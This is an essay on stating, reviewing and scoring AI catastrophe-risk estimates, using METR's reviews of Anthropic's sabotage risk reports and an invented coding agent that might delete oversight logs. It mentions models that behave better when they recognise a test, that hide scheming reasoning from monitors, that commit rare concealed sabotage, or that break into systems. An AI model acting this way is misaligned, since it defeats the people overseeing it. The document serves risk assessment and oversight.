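The developer may also be able to test the model further before deciding. In the earlier 90/10 example, the annual probability of a catastrophe is probably 0.01% but might be 5%, with a mean of 0.51%. Releasing now therefore has an expected loss of 5.1 units, while delaying has a loss of 1 unit. Without more information, the developer should delay.

Now suppose a perfect test could show which case is true. Nine times out of ten, the developer would learn that the model is fairly safe and release it, with an expected loss of 0.1 units. Otherwise it would delay, at a cost of 1 unit. The expected loss with the test is:

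0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 units

This is 0.81 units less than delaying without a test, so the test is worth running if it costs the developer no more than 0.81 units, including any time it takes.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of safe models, and also misses some dangerous ones:

| Dangerous models that the test misses | Probability of catastrophe after a clean result | Choice after a clean result | Value of the test |
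|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13% | Delay | 0 |
| 10% | 0.07% | Release | 0.24 units |
| None, and no false alarms | 0.01% | Release | 0.81 units |

The first test is worthless for this decision, even though it detects four out of five dangerous models. A clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.51% to 0.13%, which is still above the break-even point, so the developer would delay regardless of the result. If the test missed 10% of dangerous models instead of 20%, it would be worth buying.

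Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to do more testing. If a developer thinks the probability is either 0.001% or 0.05%, it is uncertain by a factor of 50, but it should release the model in either case. If it thinks the probability is either 0.3% or 5%, it should delay in either case. Further tests would not help it decide whether to release the model, though they might help with other decisions, such as how to fix the problem.

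The calculation also shows that an assessor should tell an executive how likely a particular test is to move the mean across the break-even probability, how long the test would take and what it would cost. Saying only "We have low confidence in this estimate" is not enough, because that would be true in all of these examples.

### Scales in powers of ten

Developers that don't want to publish exact figures could use a scale on which each level is ten times the one below. With the costs from the release example, it might look like this:

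| Level | Annual probability of catastrophe | Expected loss from releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 0.01 units |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 units |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 unit |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 units |
| 5 | Above 1 in 100 | More than 10 units |

The first four levels would all be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Here they are separate, and the developer should release the model at levels 1 to 3 and delay its release at levels 4 and 5.

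Such a scale measures differences by ratio, which suits small probabilities. An increase of 0.1 percentage points hardly ever matters at 50%, but an increase from 0.01% to 0.11% makes a catastrophe 11 times as likely. A forum post, *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, similarly argues for measuring the precision of forecasts in bits instead of percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 50% to 67%, roughly doubles the odds, which is a change of about one bit.

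Powers of ten also simplify arithmetic that is awkward with words. If an attack needs one step with a 1 in 10 chance and another with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the steps are independent, you add the zeros and get 1 in 10,000. The chances of separate routes to harm add up, so ten routes at 1 in 10,000 each come to about 1 in 1,000, which is one level higher.

The levels are still bands, so they have some of the faults of a risk matrix. The break-even point falls between levels 3 and 4 only because of the costs chosen for the example. If the delay prevented only half the harm, the break-even probability of 0.2% would lie inside level 4, and knowing the level would not be enough to decide. An assessor can reduce this problem by using half steps, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 in 10,000. Rounding to the nearest of these changes an estimate by a factor of less than two, which is probably smaller than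 the uncertainty in anyone's estimate for an AI catastrophe.

Readers may have trouble with such small probabilities in any format. LeClerc describes some studies in which people treated probabilities near zero as no risk, and others in which they gave small probabilities too much weight. People are more likely to give them too much weight when someone describes a gamble to them, and they tend to worry less after many occasions when nothing happened. A rating of 1 in 1,000 a year could therefore alarm readers when a developer first publishes it but barely interest them five years later, although the risk is the same.

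A scale in powers of ten could make this worse if readers see only the level. A move from level 3 to level 4 can mean ten times as many expected deaths, but it looks like a small step. Developers should print the probability next to the level.

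## Writing the statement, reviewing it and scoring it later

A useful rating states the probability of an event, exactly what that event is, how bad it would be and how good the evidence is. Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent that 1,000 companies will run on their production systems. Each company keeps oversight logs, which record the agent's actions so that staff can check them, and the developer worries that the agent might delete entries. This example and its figures are invented.

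### From the evidence to the published text

The developer first defines the event: within a year of installation, the agent deletes log entries without permission, and the company can't restore them.

Testers ran the agent 300 times in 30 scenarios and saw no deletions. After allowing for repeated scenarios and grader mistakes, this gives an upper limit of about 7% per task, which says almost nothing about a whole year. If the true rate were only 0.1% per task, an agent that did 1,000 tasks a year would delete entries at about 63% of companies:

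1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The developer therefore asks ten assessors for the annual probability at a typical company. They answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.6%, 5% and 10%. The mean is 2%. The two highest answers come from people who noticed that in 40 of the 300 runs, the agent mentioned being tested. Dropping these two answers as outliers would lower the mean to about 0.6%, removing more than two thirds of the estimated risk.

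The developer picks two reference points for severity that its customers will recognise, a one-day outage and a theft of customer data. It leaves out the chance that a missing log helps cause a catastrophe, because that needs a separate estimate.

The first column below is a statement that a developer might well publish. The second is the repaired version.

| Weak version | Finished version | Repair |
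|---|---|---|
| "The risk that the agent interferes with oversight | "This rating covers one event: the agent deletes entries from a company's oversight log without permission, and the company cannot restore them. | Defines an event that outsiders can recognise |
| is low. | Severity: the company could not reconstruct what the agent did in the missing period. We consider this worse than a one-day outage and less bad than a theft of customer data. | Separates severity from likelihood and anchors it |
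| | Likelihood: about 2% per company in the first year. Our ten assessors' estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%. | Adds a number, a range and a period |
| We have moderate confidence in this assessment, | Confidence: low. We saw no deletions in 300 test runs, but the agent mentioned being tested in 40 of them, and this many runs would probably miss a rare fault. | Gives reasons |
| although some uncertainty remains. | Dissent: two assessors chose 5% and 10%, because they think the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. | Replaces a stock caveat with an actual disagreement |
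| We will continue to monitor the situation." | What would change this: for three months, we will compare the logs at 100 companies with copies that the agent cannot reach, and publish the result by 30 June 2027. No deletions would lower our estimate to about 0.9%. Two would raise it to about 6.6%, and we would then remove the agent's access to logs." | Commits the developer to a test, a date and a response |

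The figures in the last row come from treating the disagreement as two possibilities. The developer gives 80% weight to the majority's average of 0.625% a year and 20% to the dissenters' average of 7.5%. Three months without a deletion at 100 companies would happen about 85% of the time if the majority is right, and 14% of the time if the dissenters are. A clean result would therefore cut the weight on the dissenters' view from 20% to 4%:

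0.04 × 7.5% + 0.96 × 0.625% ≈ 0.9%

One deletion would raise the estimate to only about 3%, because it could easily happen under either view.

About 6 of the 1,000 companies will lose log entries if the majority is right, and about 75 will if the dissenters are right, so customers shouldn't take the 2% to mean that 20 will. The developer could add this to the statement in one sentence.

The finished version is several times as long as the weak one, and many readers will see only a summary table. The table entry could be "about 2% per company per year (assessors 0.1% to 10%); low confidence". If company policy requires a grade such as "low", the developer can add it after the number.

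### How METR grades a risk report

A reviewer of such a statement has to decide whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer has given good reasons for it. METR grades these separately. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, each major claim gets three grades:

- *Adequacy of information* is about whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill.
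- *Analytical rigour* is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its evidence.
- *Agreement* is about whether METR thinks that Anthropic's evidence, or evidence from elsewhere, strongly supports the claim.

For the first two, "sufficient" means METR found at most minor issues. "Non-critical" means at least one significant issue that probably doesn't affect the report's key conclusion, and "critical" means an issue serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion.

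METR agreed with the main conclusion, that Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk, but graded both the information and the rigour "non-critical". It only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would reveal itself in its written reasoning, but METR replied that a model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing them down. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still thought such behaviour unlikely in Opus 4.

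METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the findings that would change the conclusion if they turned out differently. The last row of the log statement lists them. Without it, a reviewer has to guess which of many test results matter. For example, Anthropic's list included how easily outsiders could trick the model, which METR thought was barely evidence about how well it handles complex tasks.

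The review process improved the report before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

Neither Anthropic nor METR attaches a number to "very low", so METR's agreement with that grade is hard to interpret. METR calls the sabotage risk "low" in the summary of its review and "very low" in the body. Less than a year later, the difference between these two grades was front-page news in coverage of Anthropic's August report. A reviewer should give its own probability, or at least the highest probability it would still call "very low".

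Reviewers can also check whether a developer's narrower claims support its overall claim. In August 2026 Anthropic supported its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. Two suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger "very unlikely" if the four lines of evidence are separate, but not if all four depend on the same assumption. The same condition applies when combining experts' estimates.

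### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research relied on the survey of 16 employees, and METR's review of that rating shows why the grades need to be separate. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and the model's record in public use.

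Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic wrote the rating. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it decided to release the model. One correct rating is little evidence that the method is reliable, so readers have reason to be cautious about the next rating Anthropic reaches the same way.

Similarly, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which are good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour but poor evidence against sabotage that a model commits rarely and hides well, the kind that matters most for this rating.

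METR would presumably give the log statement a good grade for information, since it includes the individual estimates and the reasons for dissent. A critical reviewer might still mark it down for rigour, because the forecast for the trial assumes that one of the two groups of assessors is exactly right.

### METR's verdicts in autumn 2026

METR published three assessments of Anthropic's models and reports in October and November 2026, on quite different terms:

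| Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August report (20 October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part | Risk is low, but the methodology is questionable |
| Automated research section of the August report (5 November) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
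| Research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | The model itself, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text | A substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers |

For the October verdict, the table follows a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the October review for METR, call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its arguments follow from their premises without being able to check its facts, such as whether a safeguard the developer describes was actually switched on.

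The November review relied on much better access. METR faced no veto, and it could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR needed this right for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't assume they would have reached the same verdict.

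METR's view of Mythos 5.2 dates from 23 September, more than six weeks before METR (2026) published it. METR states this date and refers readers to its newer assessment, which used far more internal information. This is good practice, because a rating without a date can look current long after better evidence has replaced it. The wording is less good, because it mixes confidence with likelihood in the way that ICD 203 forbids. METR is "uncertain" but thinks it "unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development.

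Critics disagree about what would make such reviews more useful. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with connections like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

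Independence would not fix claims that are too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publishing it would also let readers judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

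Both criticisms are fair, but they call for different remedies. Publishing the evidence partly makes up for a reviewer's ties to the company, because readers can check the reasoning, but it can't make up for a veto, because readers never learn about a review the company has blocked. The November terms were better in this respect, although the redactions left outsiders relying on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

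### Revising a rating

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon because it had found a gap in its safeguards. Some news reports call this a downgrade, meaning that the safety verdict got worse. The new rating was still no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often without screening that would stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so misuse on these platforms would not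 have triggered an alert.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, although a grader can miss cases. The February rating was still wrong when Anthropic published it, because it relied on protections that didn't apply to 50,000 people. The risk was higher than Anthropic thought, even if little misuse occurred.

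A *correction* like this differs from an *update*. Anthropic would update a rating if a new model were more dangerous than the last one, and the old rating could still have been right when it was made. A correction means that people made decisions using a rating that was already wrong, so they may need to revisit those decisions. It also counts against the developer's record, which signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to consider when they set a safety margin.

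For the log-deleting agent, a good correction notice might read:

> "Correction, 3 March 2027. On 10 January we put the likelihood of unrecoverable log deletion at about 2% per company per year. It should have been about 4%. We had assumed that every customer kept daily copies of its logs, but about 300 of 1,000 do not. An engineer found the error on 20 February while setting up the trial. We had never checked the assumption with customers. The agent has not changed. We have written to the 300 companies and are rechecking two other ratings that relied on the same assumption. The original statement remains available, with this notice at the top."

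The notice gives the old and new figures, so readers can see how much the error mattered. It also explains how the mistake happened and how it was found, which helps readers judge whether there may be others like it. The sentence about the agent makes clear that this is a correction and not an update. The position of the notice matters too. Anthropic published its change inside a new 186-page report, where somebody who had read only the February report could easily have missed it, and ai.rud.is called the change "quiet".

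Anthropic handled a different error more thoroughly. Its first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes this partly to using an AI agent to search quickly. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number, and the scan could still have missed a similar incident that lacked the usual signs of internet access.

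METR's practice of keeping its original review online after updating it is also worth copying. METR wrote the updated review when Anthropic planned changes to the February report in response to METR's criticisms. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended the original as the record of what Anthropic had first submitted. The updated review still found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion.

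### Scoring when catastrophes are too rare to count

Nobody can score a developer on catastrophes, but anyone can score it on lesser events that happen more often. The developer keeps a log of forecasts, each with a date, an exact event, a probability, a deadline and the source that will settle the question. For the log-deleting agent, the entries might include:

- The three-month trial will find at least one deletion (result due by 30 June 2027).
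- An outside researcher will publish a way to make the agent delete logs (by 31 December 2027).
- The agent will try to open a log without permission in more than 5 of the next 200 test runs.

Someone outside the developer should hold a copy, so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. Suppose the log has 20 forecasts, and 3 of the events happen. One assessor had given 10% every time, and another had given 1%. Their Brier scores are:

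(3 × 0.9² + 17 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.130

(3 × 0.99² + 17 × 0.01²) / 20 ≈ 0.147

The second assessor's score is only slightly worse, even though 1% was a bad forecast. If the events were independent and each had a 1% chance, three or more would happen in only about 1 in 1,000 such sets of forecasts.

The *log score* separates the two assessors more clearly. It uses the probability that the assessor gave to what actually happened, which is 10% or 1% for the three events that occurred and 90% or 99% for the other 17:

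log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

As with the Brier score, lower is better. The first assessor gets 0.43 and the second 0.70.

The difference comes from how each score treats a confident mistake. For a single event that happens, the penalties are:

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
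| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which can never exceed 1. If a behaviour occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% therefore receive almost the same penalty. Under the log score, each tenfold reduction in the probability given to a behaviour that occurs adds 2.3 points to the penalty. The log score therefore suits risk ratings, where the decision to release a model can depend on the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

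A single forecast of 0% can permanently ruin a log score, even if it was a typing error. The organisers should therefore set a minimum forecast in advance, such as 0.01%, and publish both the log score and the Brier score. If an assessor has a good Brier score but a very poor log score, a few overconfident forecasts are probably the cause.

Neither score helps much if none of the events happen. After 20 forecasts without an event, an assessor who always said 0.01% will score better than one who always said 1%, whatever the true risk was. Under the log score, a single event would cancel the advantage from about 460 such forecasts, but the developer might wait decades for one. The lesser events should therefore be common enough that at least a few will probably happen.

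Twenty forecasts are also too few to distinguish between similar probabilities. If three of 20 forecast events happen, that is strong evidence against a probability of 1%, but it fits 10% and 25% about equally well. Someone who forecasts minor events well may not forecast catastrophes well. A bad score is more informative, because if minor incidents repeatedly surprise someone, readers have reason to doubt that person's "very low" probability for major ones.

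### Incentives to understate or hedge

A developer loses money if a high severity rating delays a product, so it has a reason to understate severity. Mowshowitz lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, which include one possible example. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, since people also make honest mistakes about recent incidents.

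Hedging is safer for the writer than understating, because nobody can show that "low, but with substantial uncertainty" was wrong. Scores remove this protection. Suppose an assessor really believes that an event has a 10% chance, and considers three possible answers:

| Answer | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (understating) | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.33 |
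| 50% (hedging) | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The honest answer has the best expected score under both rules. The Brier score barely penalises the understatement, which is another reason to use the log score for risks that a developer would like to understate.

Scoring forecasts works only if assessors care about their scores and can't avoid being scored. A developer could fill its log with easy questions or leave out awkward ones, so an outside organisation should choose some of the questions. It should also score a missing or undefined forecast as 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian analysts' vague forecasts. Assessors should record their probabilities before executives discuss the release date, and the developer shouldn't tie assessors' pay to whether the product ships on time.

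Outside evaluators have incentives of their own. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its criticism, while one that expects blame for a missed catastrophe but not for a false alarm may overstate the danger. If evaluators also make dated forecasts, scoring those forecasts can reveal either bias.

Readers influence developers too. The Next Web judged the filter gap the most serious thing in Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic had disclosed it voluntarily. If every disclosure brings only bad headlines, a developer has less reason to look for the next gap. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all, and so took the report as moderately good news overall. That is reasonable as long as Anthropic hasn't left out the worst mistakes, a condition thezvi also attaches. Only a reviewer with access to the underlying records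 can check whether it holds.
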